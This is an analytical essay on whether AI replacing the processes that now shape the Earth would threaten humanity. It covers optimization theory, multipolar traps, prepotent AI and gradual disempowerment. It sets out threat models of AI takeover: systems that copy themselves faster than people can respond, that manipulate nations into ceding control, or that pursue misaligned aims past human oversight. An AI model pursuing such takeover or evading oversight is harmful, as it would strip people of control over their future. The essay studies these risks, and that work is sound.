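# Whether replacing the processes that now shape the Earth would threaten humanity's existence

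## The claim, its terms and its premises

A few powerful processes shape the Earth. Natural selection shaped its living things, and human planning, markets, states and culture now determine much of what people build, farm, burn and protect. One group of arguments about existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could hold) concerns what would happen if other processes replaced these, with artificial intelligence (AI) systems the leading candidates. According to these arguments, humanity would then probably die out or suffer that permanent loss, because the new processes would push the world strongly toward particular outcomes, and few of the outcomes they could bring about would be good for people. The arguments don't depend on AI systems hating people or being conscious.

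*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, traces the idea back to the writer Samuel Butler in 1863. Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added that a machine need not be more intelligent than people to be dangerous. If it acts faster than people can follow, it may do its damage before anyone knows to switch it off, so its users need to check beforehand that the goal they have given it is what they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The wording in terms of optimization comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*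 treated natural selection and human intelligence as two cases of one kind of process and a self-improving AI as a possible third. That year he and the economist Robin Hanson debated what the first two cases imply about the third.

### What counts as an optimization process

An optimization process is anything that reliably pushes the world toward a small set of outcomes from many starting points, whether or not it has a mind. This definition follows Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). In Flint's account, a physical system is optimizing if it moves toward a small set of target conditions from anywhere in a much wider range of starting conditions, called the basin of attraction, and keeps moving toward the same targets after a disturbance.

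A tree has all three. Flint pictures a sealed block of space, 100 metres on each side, with soil, air and one tree inside. The starting points are all the arrangements of matter that include a living tree at any stage, from a planted seed onward. The targets are the arrangements in which the tree has reached its full size. There are many of these, because branches can fork in many ways, but they are a tiny share of the possible arrangements of the same atoms. If someone strips the leaves or saws off a branch, the tree keeps growing, though its final shape changes. Even a tree cut at the base can grow a new trunk. No part of the tree plans this, and Flint sees no sensible way to divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

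His mechanical example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and measures the error as (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. At each step the program computes the slope of the error, 4x(x² − 2), and changes x slightly in the direction that reduces the error. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses rise toward 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess in the computer's memory with 1.2 or 1.7 halfway through, the program still arrives at the same number.

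Flint says the basin here is every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. A negative guess leads to the negative root, and a guess of 100 makes the steps so large that the numbers diverge. Correcting this mistake helps show a point he makes elsewhere in the essay, that every basin has an edge. A system pushed past the edge stops returning to its old targets, and Flint says such a system dies. He describes an existential catastrophe in the same terms, as life on Earth moving past the outer edge of its own basin.

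Many things that move or persist fail the test. If someone nudges a satellite, it settles into a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not put back any that escapes. An asteroid could change the Earth more than any government has and still not be an optimization process, because it would not return to any particular result if something knocked it off course.

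The property also comes in degrees. A barrier can stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a capable robot built to get the ball there can move it past the barrier. The robot makes the system sturdier against obstacles but adds a new weakness, because a tiny change to its memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill just as skillfully. Flint calls this retargetability. Trees have far less of it, since making a tree grow different leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells. This is probably the most important part of his account for the argument about AI, because a process can be very good at reaching its targets while those targets depend on a small detail of how people built it.

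It also defines "aim" as used below. A process aims at an outcome if the outcome belongs to its target set, and natural selection can have aims in this sense without any intention behind them.

### How to measure optimization power

Optimization power is how strongly a process narrows outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), another essay by Yudkowsky, gives a way to put a number on it. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by how well they fit the aims of the process. Let N be the number of outcomes and n the number that rank at least as high as the one the process reached. Then

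power in bits = log₂(N / n).

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possibilities scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits corresponds to about one outcome in a million.

For example, a row of ten switches has 1,024 possible settings. Suppose settings rank higher the more switches are on. A process that turns all ten on reaches the single best setting and scores 10 bits. If it turns only nine on, 11 settings are at least as good as the result, so it scores log₂(1,024 / 11), or about 6.5 bits.

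Before using the measure, someone has to decide how likely each outcome is without optimization and how to rank the outcomes. The process alone doesn't determine either. The calculation above treats all settings of the switches as equally likely without optimization, so having all ten on scores 10 bits. If each switch were on nine times in ten by default, all ten would be on about 35% of the time, and the same result would score only about 1.5 bits. If all settings were equally likely but only the first switch mattered to the ranking, half of them would tie for best, and having all ten on would score 1 bit.

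When the process is a market or natural selection, an observer cannot ask anyone about the ranking and has to infer it from what the process does. Yudkowsky allows this inference only where it improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Without that condition, one could attribute any string of coin tosses to a mind that wanted exactly that string.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposals in this area, lists further gaps. A ranking carries no information about distances, so the second best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review tries replacing ranks with numerical values, in a version that measures every outcome against the worst possible one. This version fails because adding a disaster that has no chance of happening to the list of outcomes can shrink the score. The review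 ends without a replacement. Readers of both essays objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores effort. If one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power on his measure, though both are equally easy to press.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will calculate exact figures for most real problems and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate. That seems right, since no one can state the optimization power of the world economy in bits. The measure still gives a clear sense in which one process can be stronger than another, relative to the same ranking and the same way of counting. Anyone who holds that only a small share of possible futures suits people also has to say how they are counting the futures.

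### Dominance, replacement and catastrophe

A dominant process is an optimization process whose influence on the state of the Earth outweighs that of the others. Many optimization processes are not dominant. A beaver's dam can flood a valley, but Yudkowsky describes animal brains before humans as "pieces but not players" in the steering of the planet, because their skills were narrow (a beaver cannot work out how to build a beehive) and what each animal learned was lost when it died. Natural selection worked across every kind of organism and kept its gains. Humans eventually did both too, much faster, using language and writing to pass on skills. A dominant process need not have a centre or a leader, since an optimization process can work without either, as a market does.

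Replacement, which some writers call disruption, occurs when new optimizers become dominant in place of the old ones. It can be fast or slow, and people may or may not notice it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive route, in which a superintelligent system openly takes over, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative route involves replacement only in some cases. A society can become fragile and collapse without any new process steering what comes after, but if AI systems gradually took over decisions, that would be replacement just as an open takeover would be. The cases that matter most to the argument are those that people could not reverse. The best-known term for the technology involved is prepotent AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform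 the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way no group of humans could stop.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) reports his 2013 definition, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Humanity can lose its potential even if people survive. Greaves gives the examples of a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilization and a worldwide totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent.

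"Potential" is the ambiguous term here. Greaves concludes that it makes most sense as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. She argues against defining it as the best future still possible, using the example of a dictatorship that looks permanent but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, but nearly everyone would call the takeover a catastrophe. If potential means expected value, humanity can lose it while a good future remains possible, so long as that future has become very unlikely.

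Greaves also argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by some other kind of being need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors had the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that make humans matter. The definition above counts human extinction as a catastrophe even if such successors exist, so a reader who shares her view should treat "people would die out" and "the future would lose most of its value" as separate conclusions and ask for evidence on each.

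Authors differ on which outcomes they consider. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider only extinction, because it is relatively concrete and because people of very different outlooks agree that it matters. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or almost all humans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Estimates of "the risk from AI" that use such different definitions are estimates of different things,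 and an estimate for extinction alone should never be higher than one for the wider category.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Present conditions on Earth suit people because the processes behind them depend on people or leave them room.
2. AI could displace those processes, and people could not then bring them back.
3. Of the states the Earth could reach after that, few are survivable for the human species or good for it.
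4. The new optimizers would not aim at those few states closely enough.
5. Nothing would spare people or correct the course in time.

If all five premises hold, replacing the present processes with AI would probably end in an existential catastrophe. Premise 2 concerns only what could happen, so anyone estimating the overall chance of catastrophe also has to judge how likely the replacement is.

Shorter versions are common, and most combine several of these steps into one. Cappelen and colleagues use two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. One argument in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) is that AI systems will far surpass people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to them and lose control of the future, and that a future outside human control would probably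 be bad. Nearly all the difficulty is in that last step. A person might accept it because they think good outcomes are rare, because they expect AI systems to have the wrong goals, or because they see no way to recover from mistakes, and the evidence for each of these is quite different. The longer form is less elegant, but it lets a critic identify exactly which step they reject.

The conclusion could follow from premises 2 to 5 without premise 1, which explains why people do well now. Premise 1 is included to answer the objection that powerful and mindless processes have steered the Earth throughout human history and people are still here. AI Impacts records a version of this objection, in which the same reasoning seems to show that corporations are an existential risk because they too are more capable than any individual and pursue goals of their own. If premise 1 is true, one can reply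 that corporations consist of people and need workers and customers, whereas a largely automated economy might not. If it is false, and people have flourished under processes that did not need them and made no allowance for them, then history is evidence that human life is hardier than premise 3 implies, or that something tends to protect it.

If premise 2 is false, the argument fails. AI might never become capable enough to displace the present processes, or governments might ban the research that would make it so. Cappelen and colleagues call these a technical plateau and a cultural plateau. Premise 2 would also be false if AI took over much of the control but people could still take it back. AI could still be dangerous in all these cases. For example, a terrorist group might use a fairly modest system to design a weapon that kills most of humanity, without any new process dominating the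 Earth.

Premise 3 makes two claims: few of the states the Earth could reach are survivable, and few are good. The second could be true even if the first were false. If most of these states were both survivable and good, it would hardly matter that AI systems had careless aims. If survivable states were common but good ones rare, the danger of extinction would shrink, but the danger of a long and impoverished future would stay the same. The usual defence of the first claim is the human fragility argument, which starts from the narrow ranges of air, temperature, water and food that human bodies require.

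The rarity of good outcomes cannot settle the matter alone, because a process that aims at a rare outcome may still reach it. Almost no arrangement of bricks and timber is a house, but builders who set out to produce a particular house usually produce it. If people can give AI systems the right aims, premise 4 fails, and the same power that made the situation dangerous would keep the Earth inside the survivable region, perhaps more securely than the present processes do. Cappelen and colleagues call this future alignment, though their version requires only that the systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Much of the dispute is about the word "closely" in the premise. Critics tend to think that roughly right aims would give roughly good results, while defenders tend to think that strong optimization turns small errors into large ones.

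The remaining possibility is that the aims are wrong but people survive anyway. AI systems might leave people alone because destroying them has no benefit, keep them alive out of some weak regard for them, or benefit from bargaining with them. People might also notice that a system has dangerous goals and disable it before the damage becomes permanent, which Cappelen and colleagues call oversight. Any of these would defeat premise 5 with respect to extinction, but not all of them would defeat it with respect to humanity's potential. For example, humans kept fed and unharmed on a reserve, with no say over anything outside it, might still be living through an existential catastrophe on the wider definition.

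## Identify what shapes the Earth now and why people survive under it

Premise 1 combines two explanations of why people do well on Earth today. One is that the dominant processes depend on people, and the other is that these processes leave room for people. The explanations apply to different processes and describe different kinds of protection.

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay about the forces behind long-run change, suggests that we can roughly tell which processes are dominant by asking what a good explanation of events would mostly be about. Ten billion years ago it would have been about physics, as galaxies formed and exploding stars produced heavy metals. Ten million years ago it would have been about biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, as farming took hold, about culture. The older forces continued to operate each time, but culture overtook biological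 evolution largely because it worked faster. By this test, natural selection, deliberate planning, markets, states and culture all still matter.

### The five processes

Natural selection favours the genes that leave the most copies. It works by trial and error, without planning. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so a large change in human bodies takes thousands of years. Some bacteria divide several times a day and can become resistant to a drug within a few years. Natural selection does not depend on people, and most of the species it produced are extinct. People survive under it because it adapted their bodies to the air, food and temperatures on Earth, and because medicine and farming now usually change faster than it does.

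Deliberate planning moves the world toward whatever the planners prefer, often within months or years. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, ten years after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign to eradicate the disease. Because planners are people, they need air and food like everyone else and are unlikely to aim for a world without either. This shared need protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects any particular group, since people have often planned to conquer or destroy others.

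Markets favour profitable firms. Prices can move in seconds, and a new product can drive out an old one in a few years. Firms need workers and customers, which gives them some reason to provide what people want. *On the emergence of history's reins* adds that firms today are far from perfectly ruthless. A company can further its owners' or employees' values and still survive, partly because its rivals cannot easily expand to take its place and partly because the rivals' own staff have consciences.

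A state lasts if it can hold territory, raise money and keep enough of its people content or obedient. It can change a law in weeks, but constitutions and borders often outlive the people who drew them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to the same essay, this dependence is one source of democracy, because elites who need workers' cooperation to produce wealth have a reason to share power with them. The literature on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as institutions come to run without people, also starts from this dependence.

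Ideas and habits spread through a culture when people copy them. Culture can change within a lifetime because people learn from others besides their parents. Many practices work without anyone understanding why. People made cheese long before they knew about bacteria, and kept taboos without knowing what the taboos protected them from. A practice that quickly kills everyone who adopts it dies out with them, so the practices that last are somewhat less likely to be deadly, though smoking shows that this tendency is weak.

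### Systems with people as parts

Four of these five processes depend on people. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), Flint uses this fact to argue for concern about AI while trying to assume as little as possible. He takes no position on whether AI systems will have goals, whether there will be one or many, or how quickly they will arrive.

Flint says every powerful system people have built so far uses humans as building blocks. He calls a system powerful if small changes to its design can have much larger effects on the future of life on the planet. If all the people in the justice system were gone, for example, nobody would serve the summons in a lawsuit. Google's search engine can answer a query without human help, but it would stop without the people who maintain its software, data centres, routers and power supply. A few machines do work alone, such as the Mars rover Curiosity,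 but the rover affects the future only through the people who collect and use its data.

AI may produce the first systems that have this kind of power and do not need people, which Flint thinks is enough to justify paying attention. He is concerned because people usually deploy a powerful kind of system once they can build it, and they gradually improve anything they can tinker with, from aeroplanes to cookware. Every powerful system now includes human minds, which people have not been able to redesign in this way. A system without human parts could be improved at every level, and its power would probably grow over years or decades.

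Humans would therefore gain power quickly. They might lose it to a self-improving system after a few minutes, lose it to a tangle of AI services after decades, or keep it forever. Flint's second claim is that quick gains in human power have raised existential risk. As evidence, he points to the last ten thousand years, in which human power and existential risk both grew. He leaves out AI to avoid assuming his conclusion. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

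Companies seem to release machine learning systems at whatever pace economic incentives produce. It would be a strange coincidence if this were also the wisest pace, so humanity is probably not coordinating on one. Some helpful action probably exists, because nobody knows enough to rule out every possibility, but this reasoning gives little idea of how hard that action would be to find.

Commenters disputed the second claim. One argued that no technology before the 1940s could have ended humanity, so the record contains at most two relevant cases, nuclear and biological weapons. On this view, Michael Faraday's work on electricity raised existential risk only if the technologies it eventually led to, such as AI, are dangerous, which is what Flint set out to show. The commenter added that most inventions reduce the risk by giving people more ways to cope with a disaster such as a meteor impact.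 Flint replied that existential risk always concerns something that has not happened yet. He thinks it comes from a badly coordinated humanity having dangerous technology, so the precursors of a bioweapon also add to the risk.

The charge of circularity seems only half right. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are dangerous whatever one believes about AI, so Flint can make his case without assuming his conclusion. But two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither shows that the speed of the gain was the problem. The claim is also about danger while people hold power, so it doesn't support premise 1. It is more a reason to doubt that the present arrangement is safe.

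The building-block claim supports premise 1, but it leaves out natural selection, which ran for billions of years without humans. People can also be necessary to a system and still fare badly in it. Flint notes that the people inside a system usually cannot control it or shut it down, and that it need not serve their interests. The poultry industry, for example, cannot do without chickens, and they are the most numerous birds on Earth, but few people would want a chicken's life on an industrial farm. A system's dependence on people therefore helps explain why they still exist, but much less why many of them live well.

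### What holds competition back

*Meditations on Moloch* (Scott Alexander, 2014) is the best-known account of what else protects people. Alexander describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which each competitor can get ahead by sacrificing something that everyone values. Once all of them have done so, nobody is ahead any more and the valued thing is gone.

He illustrates this with a lake that holds a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution, and the waste from each one lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so with no filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, a gain of $299 no matter what the others do. He also costs each of the other 999 farms $1. Once four hundred owners have switched off their filters, they earn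 $600 each, less than if everybody had kept filtering, and those who still use filters earn $300. A voluntary pact to filter has the same flaw, because each owner does best if everyone else signs it and he doesn't.

Most of the world is in a better state than that lake would be. Alexander attributes this to four restraints, and he expects technology to weaken all of them.

The first is spare resources. People who live well above subsistence can have art, leisure and scruples that bring no competitive advantage. The surplus would disappear if the population grew enough to use it up. Human populations grow slowly enough to delay that for a long time, but software that could copy itself might reach that point very quickly.

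Physical limits are the second reason people survive. Alexander imagines a slave owner who cares only about output and tries giving his slaves no food or sleep. Their work suffers, and he finds that they produce more when fed and rested. The limits of the human body therefore restrict how badly he can profitably treat them. That restriction would disappear if he could replace them with machines that need no rest, or alter their bodies so that they needed none.

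Third, competitors often try to give people what they want, as when firms seek customers and politicians seek votes. This works imperfectly even now, since a coffee drinker may never learn how a plantation treats its workers. It also depends on people having something to offer in return. If machines did most of the work and received most of the income, a firm could succeed without pleasing many people.

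The last restraint is coordination, through governments, guilds, friendships and shared rules. Technology can make it easier to reach agreements and check that others keep them, but it also gives more power to anyone who wants to break them. Coordination is the only one of the four restraints that new technology could plausibly make much stronger. Physical limits and human wants protect people largely because people are the workers and customers, so both restraints would weaken if Flint's building blocks were no longer human.

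*Moloch Hasn't Won*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the pessimistic view in general terms. A process that optimizes for one thing and ignores another will by default take resources from the second, and the pressure to do so grows as the optimization becomes more powerful. The exceptions are when someone also optimizes for the second thing or when the two happen to be linked. Human labour has linked profit to human welfare in this way.

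*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this is too bleak because he assumes people are entirely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. In the fish-farm example, that alone would not be enough. An owner who valued a dollar of someone else's income at five cents would count the harm to the other farms as about $50, far less than his gain of $299. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents each to keep his filter on. But the harm he weighs grows with the number of victims, so five cents would be enough on a lake of ten thousand farms with the same damage to each. Mildly unselfish people can also agree to punish those who switch off their filters, which may cost them much less than the pollution would. Most people are not totally selfish, and real communities do escape some of these traps, but competing software may be closer to totally selfish if nobody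 has designed it to care about the victims.

### Steering at the largest scale

These restraints mostly arose without anyone designing them as a whole. *On the emergence of history's reins* argues that the world's long-run direction arose the same way. People are good at steering small and medium-sized projects, but the modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and changing climate, is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped for. They could not foresee the long-run effects of their actions, often cared more about short-term effects, and struggled to act together. People today have the same problems to a lesser degree.

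Three kinds of force shape the Earth where deliberate human effort does not. Some are human choices that have become hard to reverse, such as legal systems, political institutions and corporations. Others, such as arms races and the spread of catchy ideas, emerge from many people's interactions without anyone choosing them. For example, individual tastes for meat, passed through markets, produced a factory farming system that many people find repugnant. The rest are natural constraints, including the need to eat and the difficulty of reaching other planets. Deliberate efforts still have some effect. The essay lists the framing of the US constitution, the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations, but argues that neither the number of supporters nor their skill explains very well how such projects turned out.

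This could change. The essay defines a "Choice Transition" as a shift after which some person, group or system controls which new forces become powerful. That person, group or system would have to understand where those forces come from, care about the distant future, and be coordinated enough to act. Such control would probably last, because whoever held it could block anything that threatened it. According to the essay, such a transition is very likely at some point, but would not necessarily be good. A democratic world republic, an immortal dictator or an AI system might end up in control. AI could bring the transition about by improving foresight and coordination, or hinder it by making competition so intense that everyone has to put all their effort into competing.

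In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi takes the second possibility seriously. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

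Modern life seems to offer counterexamples. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make these countries more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure might not last. First, if fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually return people to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out the practices that do worst under any one set of conditions, but competition would do so if progress slowed.

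He sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but harmful. Separate parties could coordinate without one, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as some remote islanders could before farmers had ships able to reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then

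P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi gives no figures and treats the result as conditional on humanity neither dying out nor losing control to AI first. With illustrative probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60% that each safeguard fails to appear after the earlier ones have failed, the bound is about 25%. He concludes that a person needs very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. The formula requires a little less confidence than that, since giving each safeguard a 78% chance of appearing after the earlier ones had failed would lower the bound to about 1%. Still, 78% is a high probability to assign to a world government, since none has ever existed.

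An evolutionary future need not be bad, and Assadi leaves open how good it would be. He notes that advanced AI might prevent one, since it could preserve a set of goals without ageing or dying. For premise 1, his argument suggests that the room people now have may be temporary even if AI never replaces the processes that now shape the Earth.

### The danger without replacement

The strongest objection to using the present as a standard of safety is that the processes now shaping the Earth can themselves be dangerous. Rivalry between states and careful human planning, two of the processes that are supposed to suit people, produced a thermonuclear bomb whose makers misjudged its power. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that when the United States tested the bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The excess alone was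 about 600 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and the number it killed remains in dispute.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest risk was unaligned AI, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, unforeseen human-made dangers also at one in thirty, and nuclear war at one in a thousand. Without AI, his rounded figures still come to between 7% and 9%. These are his own judgements, and he said they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

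He put the total risk from natural hazards at just one in ten thousand, and good evidence supports this estimate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. Many other species have lasted even longer, so the evidence does not rest only on our own survival, without which no one could make this calculation. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have existed for less than one century. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for natural processes and much less so for modern states, markets and planning, whose most dangerous products are too new for us to judge their effects from experience.

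*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* (2026) takes this objection to its extreme by arguing that extinction is the default outcome for any civilization, with or without AI, though its author says the idea could easily be wrong. Suppose everyone knew that a monster would wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people funded a large but affordable defence. The author expects them to fail. Leaders who paid for the defence would lose ground to leaders who spent the money on growth or weapons, and the same would happen at every level of society. The author calls this "extinctive pressure". Competition could reward preparation if disasters were frequent and mild, just as common infections favoured immune systems, but the worst threats are rare and may leave no one to learn from them.

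Small risks also add up. At a risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving is about 90% over a thousand years, 37% over ten thousand and 0.004% over a hundred thousand. The author also argues from random growth. If shocks multiply a civilization's prospects up or down, a typical civilization grows at only μ − σ²/2, where μ is the growth rate of the average over many possible civilizations and σ measures the size of the shocks. With average growth of 2% a year and a σ of 30%, the typical civilization would shrink by 2.5% a year. The author admits that, taken literally, the argument implies that every organism and species is doomed too, and concludes only that survival requires strong corrective mechanisms.

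Such mechanisms do exist. Commenters pointed to the international ban on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, as a coordinated response to a slow global threat, though one that was fairly cheap to solve. They also noted that groups prepared for pandemics suffer less from them, and that tribes and nations that ignore their own survival tend to disappear, so selection sometimes favors caution. The author accepted much of this. The arithmetic also depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk began at 1% per century and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. The hypothesis is probably too strong, but it is a useful reminder that a modest risk is tolerable only if it eventually falls. The author adds in a footnote that a superintelligent AI could escape extinctive pressure. On that view, replacement might be the only way for any civilization to last,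 but that civilization might not include people.

Whether to compare replacement with safety or with this baseline depends on the question. The danger of replacement is a probability, and it is no smaller because other things are dangerous too. The baseline matters when someone has to decide whether to hurry or delay. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if replacement happens now, r′ the chance if it happens after a century of preparation, and b the risk from everything else during that century. Waiting gives humanity better odds if

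(1 − b)(1 − r′) > 1 − r.

If b is 7%, near the lower end of what Ord's figures imply without AI, and r is 60%, waiting is worthwhile as long as it brings the risk from replacement below about 57%. If r is only 10%, a century of preparation would have to cut it to about 3%. So the baseline risk adds little to the case for haste if replacement would probably be catastrophic, as the argument concludes, but it could be decisive if the danger is small. The calculation assumes that a successful replacement would end the other risks. If they would continue, there is less to gain by hurrying.

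## Ask whether AI could become the main influence and whether people could stop it

According to Premise 2, AI could displace the processes that now shape the Earth, and people could not then restore them. The premise's defenders describe two ways this could happen. Somebody might release a technology that no one can stop. Or economies, states and cultures might gradually come to need people less, until people lacked the means to take back control.

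### A technology that no one can stop

Critch and Krueger, who introduced the term prepotent AI, compare the AI's impact on the Earth with humanity's, including the effects of farming and industry. They call a change unstoppable only if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. People might still influence the form of such a change, because altering it does not count as stopping it.

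Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. Ten thousand programs owned by rival companies could therefore be prepotent together, even if each had its own off switch. A system could also become prepotent long after people started using it. Critch and Krueger count that moment as a deployment too, because people lose control either way.

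Critch and Krueger think such a technology is probably possible. Natural selection produced humans, and there is no obvious reason why they should be the best possible at controlling physical surroundings. Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might make an AI system prepotent.

One is technological autonomy, the ability to do new research better than the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. A system with this ability could build other prepotent systems. It could also expand its physical operations until people were as helpless against it as other animals have been against human industry.

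A system might also copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for civilization to respond. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that kills a large animal by taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system.

The last is social acumen, enough skill at manipulation to make nations give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. The example given is the Holocaust, which one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about during a time of political unrest.

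Technological autonomy seems the most convincing of these, because a system that had it could probably acquire the other two. A program can copy itself in minutes, but each copy needs a computer, and a chip factory takes years to build. Fast replication alone would let the program spread only to hardware that people had already made and were still willing to power. The Holocaust shows how much harm persuasion can lead to, but other countries defeated Germany, so it is not an example of influence that nobody could stop.

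None of this requires superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. A system could be prepotent because of its skill at engineering and still have poor judgement about many other things. Critch and Krueger also avoid the concept because the usual arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable assume that it acts roughly like a rational agent, which their definition of prepotence does not. So a weakness in AI refutes premise 2 only if people could use that weakness to keep control.

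The condition about unanimous agreement makes prepotence a demanding standard. A technology that people could stop by all agreeing to is not prepotent, even if they never manage to agree. Critch and Krueger mention that humanity could die out while able to prevent it at every point along the way, but they set this possibility aside. It matters a great deal for premise 2, because a change that people could reverse in theory but never would in practice displaces the old processes as permanently as one they could not reverse. The gradual route mostly involves changes of this kind.

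### How institutions could stop needing people

The researchers who coined the term "gradual disempowerment" argue that people could lose their influence through small improvements in AI, without any system trying to seize power. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the argument, which rests on six claims.

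1. Economies, states and other large social systems are fairly well aligned at present, meaning that they do roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
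4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will be better at collecting the rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

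The second claim resembles Flint's point about human building blocks, and the third is about what happens when the blocks are no longer human, which differs a little in each system.

If AI does people's work for less, wages fall and workers spend less. Firms would then sell more to governments, owners of capital and one another. By producing what these customers want, firms could stop producing what people need, even without any hostility to people.

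States with automated police and armies would depend less on the obedience of their staff. A government that orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, and automation would remove that worry. AI could also help a state watch its citizens and shape their opinions, which would make it harder for them to organise resistance.

Culture weakly filters out deadly practices, but only because people are the ones who adopt them. If AI systems produce most of the stories, arguments and conversation, and act on much of it themselves, a set of ideas could spread widely without benefiting its human followers at all.

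A small example shows how a state's incentives could change. In a hypothetical country with a yearly output of 100, workers receive 60 in wages and the owners of capital receive 40. The state taxes both at 30%, so it collects 18 from wages and 12 from owners. A programme of schools and clinics costs 4 and raises wages from 60 to 75. The extra wages bring in 4.5 in tax, which is more than the programme costs, so ministers have a reason to fund it even if they care only about revenue.

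Then AI takes over most of the work. Output triples to 300, but wages fall to 15. At the same tax rate, the state collects 90, with 4.5 from wages and 85.5 from owners. The programme now raises wages by 3.75 and brings in only about 1.1 in tax, so it loses 2.9 a year. The state could afford it more easily, since it would take up about 4% of the budget instead of 13%, but ministers who cared only about revenue would cut it.

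The workers would lose bargaining power too. A general strike would once have cost the state at least 60% of its revenue, but now it would cost 5%. Ministers would have more to fear from a few companies leaving, because the departure of a tenth of the owners' businesses would cost 9.5%.

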